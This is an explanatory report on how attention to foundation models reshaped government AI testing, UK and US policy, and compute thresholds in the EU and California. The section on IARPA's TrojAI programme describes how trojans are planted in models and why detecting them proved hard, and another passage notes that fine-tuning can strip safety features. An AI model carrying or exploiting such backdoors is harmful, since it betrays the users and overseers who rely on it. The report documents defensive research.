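# How Attention to Foundation Models Changed Government Testing and Regulation of AI

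## Foundation models, and how governments tested AI before them

A foundation model is a large AI model that its developer trains on broad data and that other people can then adapt to many tasks. ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on one. In the four years since, governments have set up institutes to test such models, directed security agencies to work on them and written laws about them. Before ChatGPT's release, the US government had already tested face recognition software for years, its research agencies had run contests to find sabotaged models and doctored videos, and the European Commission had drafted an AI law. Because foundation models have no particular job, they were a poor fit for this earlier work, which was designed for AI systems that do.

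### What counts as a foundation model

The term "foundation model" comes from Stanford University's *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), which applied it to any model that learns from broad data and that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. Developers usually train these models by self-supervision, for example by hiding a word in ordinary text and having the model predict it from the words around it. Nobody has to label the text by hand, so the cost of labelling no longer limits how much data the model can learn from. People can then adapt the model by training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset (fine-tuning) or by giving it a written description of the task (a prompt).

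The Stanford group rejected the term "general-purpose model" because it doesn't convey that these models are unfinished. A foundation is something others build on, and its faults pass into what they build. In 2021, Google's search engine already used a foundation model called BERT, and Bommasani and colleagues noted that almost all leading language systems were adapted from one of a few such models.

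European legislators later chose the term that Stanford had rejected. EU law defines a "general-purpose AI model" as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, so the legal test depends more on what the model can do than on how it was made. The term covers roughly the same models as "foundation model", and *Evaluation of foundation models*, from the British research body the Ada Lovelace Institute, treats the two as near-synonyms. Neither term has a precise boundary. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a proposal for rules on the most capable models, counts training data as broad if it covers many economically or strategically useful tasks. Weather records would fail that test, and a model that only generates music has a much narrower range of uses than a language model. But the paper concludes that such vague notions may not be suitable for a regulation.

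A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time, so models lose this status as more capable ones appear. OpenAI's GPT-3 was a frontier model in 2020 but is far from being one now.

A multimodal model takes in or produces more than one kind of data, such as text, images, sound and video. OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from images and text together, is an early example. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its parameters (the numbers set during training) and run it. BERT was open-weight, but GPT-3 was not. Customers sent text to GPT-3 through OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI could change the model or cut off access. A developer cannot do that with copies of an open-weight model that other people have already downloaded.

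### Why a general model is harder to test than a face matcher

Face-matching software does one thing. It turns each of two photographs into a list of numbers, compares the lists and produces a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold *T* chosen by the operator, the software declares a match. There are two ways for it to be wrong, and an evaluator with enough labelled photographs can count both:

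- False match rate = pairs showing different people that score *T* or higher ÷ all pairs showing different people
- False non-match rate = pairs showing the same person that score below *T* ÷ all pairs showing the same person

Raising *T* lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate. Setting it requires judging which error is more harmful. At a secure door, a false match lets in an impostor, while a false non-match usually means that an employee has to try again.

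Nobody can calculate equivalent fractions for GPT-3, because the denominator would be all the tasks people might give it, and there is no list of those. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, against 1.5 billion for GPT-2, and at that size it could take on a new task from a prompt alone, with no further training. Bommasani and colleagues describe this ability as "neither specifically trained for nor anticipated to arise". A test plan written before training would therefore have left out the model's most important ability.

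A second difficulty is the lack of theory. People who test an aircraft part or a drug can use physics or biology to argue that a result will hold outside the test. Foundation models have no comparable theory, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024), so a good score on one set of questions gives limited assurance about the next set.

What evaluators can do is split the problem up. There are four things they can measure, and a model that answers medical questions can serve as the example for each:

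- Capability, or what the model can do when the tester tries to get the best out of it: for instance, the share of written case histories for which it names the right diagnosis.
- Tendency, or what it does when nobody is steering it: how often it makes up a drug dose when it lacks the information to give one.
- The strength of safeguards, meaning the measures a developer adds to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Here experts act as attackers (red-teaming) and try to get instructions for a poisoning out of a model that its developer has trained to refuse.
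- Effect on people: whether patients who consult the model choose the right treatment more often than patients who do not.

A model could score very well on diagnosis and still leave patients worse off, if they trust it most in the cases it gets wrong. Test results can also become outdated. Fine-tuning can override a model's safety features, as the Ada Lovelace Institute warns, so a finding about safeguards may apply only to the version tested.

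### NIST's face recognition tests

The most developed government testing of AI before 2022 was the Face Recognition Vendor Test, run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. Developers submitted their software as compiled files with a standard interface, so NIST could test it without knowing how it worked. NIST ran the software on photographs the developers had never seen, without retraining or adjusting it, and published the error rates next to the developers' names.

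This produced a clear record of progress. In a test of 127 algorithms on 26.6 million photographs, NIST (2018) found that 0.2% of searches failed to find a matching photo that was in the database, compared with 4% in 2014 and 5% in 2010. A year later, NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) reported rates below 0.1% for the two best algorithms on a database of 12 million people, if an investigator looked through the top 50 candidates. The lowest error rate in that round, on a smaller database, was 58 misses in 154,549 searches. The staff could sort so few failures by cause (ageing, bruised or bandaged faces, a second face printed on a T-shirt), which would probably be impractical for all the failures of a chatbot.

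Even so, measuring a system's error rate did not settle whether the system was good enough. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, ran 189 algorithms on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people and broke the errors down by sex, age, and race or country of birth. False non-match rates usually differed between groups by a factor of less than three, but false match rates often differed by a factor of ten and sometimes by more than a hundred. With the higher-quality photographs, false match rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for Eastern Europeans, although a number of algorithms developed in China did well on East Asian faces. False match rates were two to five times higher for women than for men.

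Nearly all working systems apply one fixed similarity threshold to everybody. If photographs of different people from one group tend to get higher similarity scores, more of those pairs will be falsely matched. If a threshold gives one false match in 10,000 comparisons for one group, a group with a rate a hundred times higher will get one in 100. Many academic studies had hidden this effect by holding the false match rate constant for each group and comparing only the false non-matches.

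Grother and colleagues acknowledged that they did not look for causes and used no images from the internet or surveillance video. They also did not study how human reviewers handle the candidates that the software returns, which in police work may decide whether the wrong person comes under suspicion. Of the four objects of evaluation, the study tested capability and little else. They also noted that nobody had formally specified, for any biometric application, how large a difference between groups is tolerable, and setting that limit was left to someone other than NIST.

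### Doctored media and sabotaged models

In two research programmes, NIST tested detection tools, using manipulated images or AI models as the test material.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the first, called Media Forensics or MediFor. It aimed to build software that could judge automatically whether an image or video was authentic. NIST had to build test sets with known answers, and it is nearly impossible to work out afterward how someone altered a picture, so the people who made the fakes logged each step in a journaling tool as they went. Besides detecting whether and where an image or video had been manipulated, contestants had to check whether a photo came from a particular camera or event, and trace an image's origins through a pool of about two million others.

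*Media Forensics Challenge Evaluation Overview* (Fiscus and Guan, 2020) reports the results of the 2020 round, which used about 20,000 images and 2,500 videos. The main measure was the area under the curve, which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine item. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The best result was 0.80 for images and 0.92 for video. With 5% of genuine items wrongly flagged, however, the detectors caught only 44% of manipulated images and 27% of manipulated videos. If one in a hundred images on a platform were fake, a detector with these error rates would flag 44 of the 100 fakes in every 10,000 images, along with 495 genuine images, so more than nine in ten alarms would be false.

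The scores also depended heavily on the test material. One system had an AUC of 0.81 over all manipulations and 0.97 on the subset that had been through social media processing. A later DARPA programme, *Semantic Forensics*, widened the task to media that combine several kinds of data, and to inferring who made a fake and whether they meant harm.

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran the second programme, TrojAI. A trojan is a hidden behaviour, planted in a model, that stays dormant until a particular trigger appears. In the standard example, given in *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020), an attacker takes a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them, labels them as speed limit signs, and adds them to the training data. The trained model identifies ordinary stop signs correctly but misidentifies any with a yellow square.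 IARPA worried about trojans because agencies often obtain models from outside suppliers, or adapt someone else's foundation model, and never see the training data.

The first round opened in June 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that NIST and its partners trained 1,200 image classifiers for it. They gave contestants 1,000 to practise on, kept 100 sealed for scoring, and held back another 100 to catch teams that had tuned their detectors to the sealed set through repeated attempts. Over the whole programme, about half the models contained a trojan. Each detector ran on NIST's machines without an internet connection and had to return the probability that a given model contained a trojan. By the autumn of 2022, the rounds had moved on from models that classify traffic signs to models that classify or summarise text and models that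 locate objects in a scene.

The programme at first scored detectors mainly by cross-entropy. Under this measure, a detector that gives probability *p* to a trojan in a clean model receives a penalty of −ln(1 − *p*), which is 2.3 for *p* = 0.9 and 6.9 for *p* = 0.999, although both are the same wrong answer. Teams put a lot of effort into making their most confident predictions less extreme, and the programme eventually switched to AUC.

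A more basic problem was defining a trojan. A model that consistently misreads one type of sign may have been sabotaged or may just be badly trained, and the two look alike from the outside. Detectors raised false alarms of this kind throughout the programme. Reese and colleagues also found that models pick up "natural" trojans by learning false shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, which an attacker could exploit just as effectively as planted ones. Methods that worked on images often failed on text until the teams had substantially reworked them. When the programme later reached large language models, the number of possible inputs made the established detection methods computationally infeasible. TrojAI is probably the closest precedent for testing a foundation model's tendencies, and it is discouraging because the bad behaviour was hard to find even though the testers had planted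 it themselves.

### A draft law organised by use

Legislators, meanwhile, focused on how AI was used. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), published that April as the first draft of the AI Act, based each legal duty on a system's purpose. It banned certain particularly harmful practices. Systems for high-risk uses had to meet requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, and pass a conformity assessment before reaching the market. Pingen (2021) lists border control and the administration of justice among these uses. For chatbots and deep fakes, the proposal required only transparency, such as telling people they are talking to a machine. The rules did not cover spam filters or other minimal-risk systems.

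This logic works rather well for face recognition, where the danger depends on the use. Identifying people at a distance in a crowd counted as high-risk, but unlocking a phone with the same technique did not. The European Commission could argue that it was sparing harmless applications needless cost.

This approach works much less well for a model like GPT-3, which had been on the market for almost a year by then. One customer could use it to write advertisements and another to sort asylum applications. Under the draft, the heavy duties would fall on the company that built the asylum tool, which would have to answer for the quality of training data it had never seen, in a model it could not inspect. The firm that trained the model was best placed to test it, but would not have these duties because it had not offered the model for any high-risk purpose. A general chatbot would need little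 more than a label, regardless of its capabilities. Later that year, the Council of the EU (2021) added a first article on general-purpose AI systems to its version of the text, but the law was still under negotiation when ChatGPT appeared.

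## How foundation models reached the top of the government agenda, 2022 to 2023

In December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT's release, the UK's AI Council urged ministers in a memo to build up British capability in large language models, the foundation models that process and write text. The Council, whose twenty members came from companies, universities and public bodies, had advised the government since 2019. It described the models mainly as an opportunity that Britain was about to miss. By November 2023, the UK was hosting a summit on the models' dangers and setting up an institute to test them.

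### The case for a British model

The AI Council's memo *The UK Large Language Models opportunity* (2022) warned that the government risked "handing the keys to a strategically significant technology to overseas companies". American and Chinese firms were making most of the investment, while British start-ups lacked long-term capital and academics lacked computing power. The Council wanted the government to become an early customer for the technology, buy from British-owned AI specialists and explore ways to build a national model. The memo cites GPT-3 as its example of recent progress and never mentions ChatGPT, so the Council probably reached its view before the public had heard of the technology.

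The Council also warned in the memo that hostile states might use the models to spread disinformation, and that within two to five years someone might train one to scan code for weaknesses and write attacks that exploit them. It cited these dangers as reasons to own a model, but did not propose testing the models already on sale.

That idea came four months later, in the AI Council's *The UK foundation models opportunity* (2023), a briefing led by Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning. It lists seven functions that a national capability should perform, including economic growth, open research and national security. The first is a "proving ground" for testing what foundation models can and cannot do before anyone deploys them. The inspiration was NACA, the forerunner of NASA, which the US government set up in 1915 because it feared losing its lead in aviation to Europe.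 NACA's engineers and pilots tested aircraft built by others, in wind tunnels and in flight, and by the Second World War they were testing each new aircraft before deployment.

The proposal comes close to describing what the government set up seven months later, although AI testers have no theory like the one NACA could rely on. The briefing lists bias, false information, job losses and monopoly among the harms, but not human extinction.

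### From ChatGPT to the extinction statement

By then, foundation models were famous. ChatGPT had gained 100 million monthly users in two months, faster than any earlier consumer application, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Foundation models in the public sector* (2023). OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* (2023) reports that OpenAI put GPT-4's score on a simulated bar exam at around the top 10% of test takers, while the previous model had scored in the bottom 10%.

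Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. AI researchers and company chief executives signed it, but no leading developer paused. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) describes how the debate then split, with much of the press coverage turning to human extinction while the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and her co-authors replied that regulators should concentrate on harms that were already happening.

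In early May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google and warned of the technology's dangers. The public relations firm BCW put the news at the top of its client newsletter. At the end of the month Hinton signed a second letter, a single sentence from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70% of 1,001 US voters polled in July agreed with the sentence, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates a year later. People could agree with it without committing to a particular policy or to paying for one.

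Other parts of government saw different problems in the same models. On 4 May 2023, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority opened a review of competition and consumer protection in the market for foundation models (*AI Foundation Models*, 2023).

### Hearings and promises in Washington

On 16 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license the most capable models. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, also wanted an agency. Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed and asked the senators to regulate particular uses of AI, the approach of the EU's original draft law. Two months later Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned the same subcommittee that within two or three years models might enable many more people to carry out biological attacks. Because this was a claim about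 what a general model could do, a government would need to test the model to check it.

On 21 July 2023, without waiting for Congress to legislate, the White House obtained voluntary commitments from seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). The companies promised to have staff and outside experts test their models before release, including for biological and cyber risks. They also promised to share information about dangers with governments and each other, protect unreleased model parameters from theft, and develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and images. Most of the commitments applied only to future models more powerful than any then on the market, and so did not cover GPT-4. There was no penalty for breaking them, and they did not specify who the outside experts should be. Eight more companies joined in September. On 30 October President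 Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report test results for models trained with more than a set amount of compute.

### Two taskforces and a summit

The British government had announced a taskforce on foundation models on 13 March, in an update to its foreign and defence strategy. On 24 April it gave the taskforce an initial £100 million to work on safe deployment, national security and better public services (UK government, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, 2023). The taskforce's first head, a civil servant who also ran digital regulation, briefed the AI Council two days later, according to the council's minutes (AI Council, 2023).

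In June ministers appointed Ian Hogarth to lead the Foundation Model Taskforce. Hogarth, a technology investor, had argued in the *Financial Times* that spring for slowing the race to "God-like AI". The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* quotes Prime Minister Rishi Sunak on building British leadership in AI safety. The AI Council held its last meeting on 21 June. The minutes (AI Council, 2023) record that the department would in future consult a wider pool of advisers as needed, and would invite the Council's members to join it.

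In September the Foundation Model Taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce. The new name was narrower, because most foundation models are not frontier models. For example, an employer's use of an old, cheap model to screen job applicants would clearly concern a foundation model taskforce, but probably not a frontier one.

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024). Although the summit focused on frontier models, *After the Summit* (2023) quotes a passage from the declaration saying that governments also need to address human rights, fairness, bias and privacy. At the summit, the UK announced an AI Safety Institute, which grew out of the Taskforce.

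In eleven months, Britain's main project had changed from owning a model to testing other people's. In August 2024 a new Labour government withdrew £1.3 billion that its predecessor had promised for national computing power, including £800 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). The government revived the supercomputer the following year.

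### How much attention rose

Several groups have counted mentions of AI before and after ChatGPT's release. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) draws on 5,846 articles mentioning AI that 18 popular English-language news sites published in the six months on either side of the release. Stanford HAI's annual reports count mentions in legislatures, and its *AI Index Report 2026* adds a count of witnesses at congressional hearings on AI.

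| Count | Before | After | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles mentioning AI, monthly average | 132 (June to November 2022) | 842 (December 2022 to May 2023) | 6.4 | Ryazanov and colleagues |
| Witnesses at US congressional hearings on AI | 18 (2022) | 131 (2023) | 7.3 | Stanford HAI |
| AI bills proposed in the US Congress | 88 (2022) | 181 (2023) | 2.1 | Stanford HAI |
| Mentions of AI in legislative proceedings, 80 countries | 1,247 (2022) | 2,175 (2023) | 1.7 | Stanford HAI |
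| AI-related laws passed, 128 countries | 39 (2022) | 28 (2023) | 0.7 | Stanford HAI |

The news figure is probably somewhat high. Ryazanov and colleagues included "ChatGPT" in their search terms, which could only find articles published after the name existed, and they searched through Google, which may favour recent pages. They also left out subscription sites such as the *New York Times*, which politicians may be more likely to read. Their abstract gives a tenfold rise, but their monthly averages show a rise of about sixfold.

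The counts of legislative mentions depend heavily on method. A year after reporting 2,175 mentions for 2023, Stanford HAI changed its sample of countries and began counting multiple mentions in the same legislative session as one. The 2023 total fell to 1,557. The UK, which had led the cumulative ranking with 1,490 mentions, dropped to 710 and second place behind Spain, even though the new count covered an extra year. Rankings of parliaments by their attention to AI are therefore unreliable.

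Mentions of AI in the US Congress and UK Parliament were already rising in 2020, before ChatGPT's release, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). Stanford HAI's original series grew almost tenfold between 2016 and 2023, which implies roughly a fivefold increase before 2023 began. ChatGPT sped up this existing trend, but comparing two years cannot separate its effect from those of GPT-4 and the open letters.

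A keyword count also includes speeches that mention AI only in passing. Bruinsma and colleagues read all 318 Swedish opinion pieces their search found and judged only 74 to be really about AI. None of these counts separates foundation models from face recognition, self-driving cars or anything else called AI.

AI was a minor subject for parliaments as a whole, even though it was at the top of the agenda for some prime ministers and committees. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) analysed 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments and found that AI came up in 1.06% of speeches in 2023 and 1.70% in 2026. The data start in 2023, so they cannot show what ChatGPT changed.

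Attention produced proposals much faster than laws. Of the 181 AI-related bills in Congress in 2023, one passed. Worldwide, the number of new AI-related laws fell to 28, and only two of those dealt mainly with AI. This isn't surprising, because laws passed in 2023 had often been under discussion since before ChatGPT. The jump in witnesses is perhaps the best evidence of deliberate interest, since a committee has to decide to hold a hearing and choose whom to invite.

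### Was there a policy window?

In 1984, the American political scientist John Kingdon published a framework to explain why an issue that specialists have discussed for years suddenly becomes urgent. In it, problems, policies and politics develop in three more or less separate streams. Officials notice problems, often because of a dramatic event. Specialists work out policies, whether or not anyone wants them yet. Politics shifts with elections, new ministers and the public mood. When the streams meet, a "policy window" opens for a while, and people he called policy entrepreneurs use it to push proposals they already had.

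*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Automatic Detection of Sexually Explicit Content* (2026) applies this framework to age ratings for song lyrics, and *AI Governance in the GCC States* (2025) applies it to the plans of Gulf monarchies. A theory that fits cases this varied may be hard to disprove, so it helps to spell out what it implies for Britain.

If Kingdon was right, the policy should be older than the event that made it popular, and this is partly true. The AI Council argued for national capability without mentioning ChatGPT. But its plan for a proving ground, which is much closer to what ministers eventually created, dates from April 2023, after GPT-4 had been released and the debate over a pause had begun.

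The attention to foundation models probably also changed what ministers thought the problem was. The government announced its taskforce a day before GPT-4's release and before either open letter, so the letters cannot have led to its creation, but they may well have redirected it. The Taskforce's emphasis moved toward safety between April and June, the period in which Hinton resigned, the Senate held its hearing and the extinction statement was published. The timing suggests that these events contributed to the shift, but it doesn't show what persuaded Sunak.

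Public pressure probably mattered less than the Prime Minister's own interest. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, suggested that Sunak might want a legacy and a distraction from troubles at home, but thought people should take him at his word because the summit was unlikely to win many votes. *AI Governance in the GCC States* argues that directives from the top drive all three streams in the Gulf states, and Britain in 2023 looks a little similar.

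The idea that separate streams happened to meet fits worst, because one person, Matt Clifford, helped to supply the policy, describe the problem and arrange the politics. He ran an investment firm that builds technology start-ups and chaired ARIA, a public agency that funds research. He also attended a ministerial roundtable on AI in June and then, according to a UK Parliament transcript, served as one of the Prime Minister's two representatives for the summit.

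Policy windows also close in Kingdon's theory, and this one closed at least partly. Over the next two years, new governments took office in London and Washington. By February 2025 the summit series had moved to Paris and was called the "AI Action Summit". US vice president JD Vance announced there, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety", according to Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*. Kingdon's theory explains the timing of British policy better than it explains the content.

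### Who advised the governments

Companies had good access from the start. The AI Council included a Google DeepMind executive and Marc Warner of Faculty, a firm that sells AI services to government. At the June roundtable, 16 of the 17 outside guests on the UK government (2023) attendance list came from companies. The other was Clifford, and no guest represented a university, a union or a charity. This is weak evidence because it covers only one meeting, and ministers may have seen other groups separately.

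Academics were prominent too. In Sweden, they wrote 31 of the 74 opinion pieces that Bruinsma and colleagues analysed, while people from companies wrote 15 and politicians wrote 14.

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, was paying for AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Open Philanthropy had long treated catastrophic risk from AI as a priority. It was also a major funder of the Center for AI Safety, which wrote the extinction statement and then became one of the British Taskforce's first partners.

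Civil society groups mostly tried to influence the government from outside, through reports and letters. In July 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) made 18 recommendations to the government and the Taskforce. On the summit's second day, 19 faith, belief and civil society leaders asked the technology secretary to let all parts of society contribute to the rules, according to Theos' *Joint letter raises concerns around AI* (2023).

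Critics said that this pattern of access had shaped the agenda. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) collects their arguments that talk of extinction makes a company's product sound powerful, lets executives call for regulation of hypothetical future systems while avoiding rules on the ones they sell, and draws attention away from copyright and surveillance. Some insiders were also uneasy. On 6 June Lawrence (2023), who had led the AI Council's April briefing, wrote to the technology secretary to warn against "simplistic narratives around existential threats" and to defend the government's existing plan, which relied on established regulators.

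This charge is partly right. The Taskforce did narrow its name and focus from foundation models to frontier models while people worried about extreme risks were gaining influence. It is less clear that corporate interest caused the change. The AI Council also included company executives, and its papers did not mention extinction. At the Senate hearing, OpenAI and IBM asked for different things. Industry's share of witnesses at congressional AI hearings was 28% in 2021–22 and 27% in 2023–24, according to Stanford HAI figures, and rose to 37% only in 2025. Many more company witnesses testified in 2023 because Congress held many more hearings, and the number of witnesses from other groups grew as well.

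People who defend governments for relying on AI companies' advice usually argue that officials had nobody else to ask. Hogarth wrote in the Taskforce's first progress report that the department employed one full-time frontier AI researcher when he arrived. Few people had trained frontier models, most of them worked for a handful of companies, and only those companies could give officials access to unreleased models. The Mercatus Center's *An AI Paradigm Shift* found that American policymakers were also falling behind and urged them to learn enough to question engineers properly.

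This defence is convincing about who should run the tests, but deciding which harms to test for takes other kinds of knowledge. The Mercatus Center gives the example of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force, an American advisory panel made up almost entirely of computer scientists. Artists were already protesting that companies had trained image generators on their work without consent, but one panel member had not heard of the issue when interviewed.

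## How governments decide which models to watch

By the end of 2023, several governments wanted to monitor the most capable AI models. To do this through a law or a reporting rule, they needed a test that a company could apply to its own model. The meaning of "frontier" changed too much to serve as one. The White House, and later legislators in Brussels and California, settled on training compute, the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a legal duty applies or a regulator presumes a risk.

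### Estimating training compute

A developer can estimate the training compute of a typical language model, *C*, from two numbers:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

*N* is the number of parameters, and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes during training. For each token, the computers do about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction, and then about four more operations per parameter to work out how to adjust it. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and processed 15.6 trillion tokens:

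*C* ≈ 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is almost four times the level at which the EU presumes a model poses a "systemic risk" (10^25), but less than half the level that triggered reporting in the United States (10^26).

The formula suits models that use all their parameters on every token. Developers can also work from their hardware records, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either method. The hardware formula is:

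*C* = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed of one chip × share of peak speed achieved

One of the Commission's examples is an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours to train, or 7.2 × 10^8 chip-seconds. If each chip has a peak speed of 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second and runs at 50% utilisation, training used about 10^23 FLOP.

Deciding what compute to count is harder. Under the EU guidelines, a developer checking a model against the 10^25 FLOP line should include the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating any private training data with another model. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments, and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs the new model learned to imitate (distillation). The estimate may be off by up to 30%, so a developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP,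 below the line, could have used 1.04 × 10^25.

### The lines that governments drew

| Rule | Training compute | Further conditions | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110, general line | Over 10^26 | None | Revoked January 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110, biology line | Over 10^23 | Training data mainly biological sequences | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, presumption of systemic risk | Over 10^25 | Developer may contest it | Enforceable since August 2026 |
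| European Commission guideline, general-purpose model | Over 10^23 | Model generates text or speech, or makes images or video from text | In use, not binding |
| California's SB 53 | Over 10^26 | Extra duties if the developer's annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Law since September 2025 |

The US Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) defined the models of concern mainly by their abilities, such as making it substantially easier for non-experts to produce biological weapons. The compute figures in the table were a stopgap until the Commerce Secretary set technical conditions for reporting. Companies also had to report any data centre with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. At full capacity, such a centre would perform 10^26 operations in less than twelve days.

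EU law singles out models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to qualify. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but it must supply evidence, such as benchmark results. The Commission will not accept safeguards as grounds for an exception because, in its view, the risk remains and the developer must still manage it.

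This exception is likely to become more important, because the capability standard rises whenever someone releases a better model, while the numerical threshold stays the same. The European Commission's *Article 51*, in the version of 27 July 2026, still sets the threshold at 10^25, although legislators had just amended other parts of the Act. The developer of a middling model that passes 10^25 today can fairly argue that the model is no longer among the most advanced.

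The EU's lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP of training compute, helps determine whether a model is general-purpose. The Commission's working paper had proposed about 10^22 (Orrick, *EU Commission*, 2025). The Commission raised it because its example models below 10^23 came from academic and nonprofit groups that had trained them only for research. The test also considers what a model can generate, which excludes systems for playing chess or forecasting the weather, however much compute they used. A model that meets both criteria can still fall outside the category if it does only one job. The Commission's examples include a speech transcriber and a music generator, each trained with 10^24 FLOP.

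California's SB 53 uses the old US threshold of 10^26 operations. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that anyone who trains a foundation model with more operations than this is a "frontier developer", and that those with revenue above $500 million have additional obligations. The state's technology department must advise the legislature every year on whether to update these definitions.

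### How many models pass them

By mid-2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models from 12 developers that were trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that it could not rule out. It gave numerical estimates of training compute for 25 of the 33. Only two of those estimates were above 10^26 FLOP: 4.6 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok-3 and a speculative 1.5 × 10^26 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

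Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data trained with more than 10^26 operations, the general reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110. President Trump had revoked the order a month earlier, so as far as anyone outside the companies knows, no model on the market passed the threshold while the order was in force. The order also covered planned training, so the threshold may still have been useful.

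More models now exceed the compute thresholds. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. Notable models include, for example, those that are widely used, highly cited or expensive to train. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's systemic-risk threshold by the end of 2028. Many more models pass the Commission's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* (2025) cites an Epoch AI count of at least 201 such models in July 2025, with 126 more possible.

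All these figures are rough because most leading developers no longer publish the information outsiders need to calculate them. Epoch AI rates nine of its 33 entries as high-precision, and none of those comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

### The case for compute

The main advantage of using training compute is that developers can estimate it before training begins. They have to plan and reserve chips well before a large training run, so they know roughly how much compute it will need. The Commission expects them to make their estimate at that point. Test results are available only after training, and user numbers only after release, which is too late for some precautions. For example, a duty to protect a model's parameters from theft should apply as soon as the parameters exist.

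Compute also tracks ability, at least loosely. When developers didn't disclose their training compute, Epoch AI estimated it from benchmark scores. On models whose compute it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. This relationship is close enough to distinguish a model trained with 10^23 FLOP from one trained with 10^25, but not to show that a model just above a compute threshold is more capable than one just below it.

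A third attraction of compute thresholds is that most companies never come near the higher ones. When the European Commission explained its choice of 10^25 FLOP, it said that training a model with that much compute cost tens of millions of euros. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists the light burden on companies below the threshold as a key advantage, and predicts that governments will raise the threshold over time so that it continues to affect only a few systems.

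The Commission also liked that training compute reflects both a model's size and its amount of training in one number. Its guidelines include a model with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, which used 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, and a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, which used 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. A threshold of one billion parameters would cover only the larger model, even though the smaller one took more compute to train.

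### How capable models stay below the line

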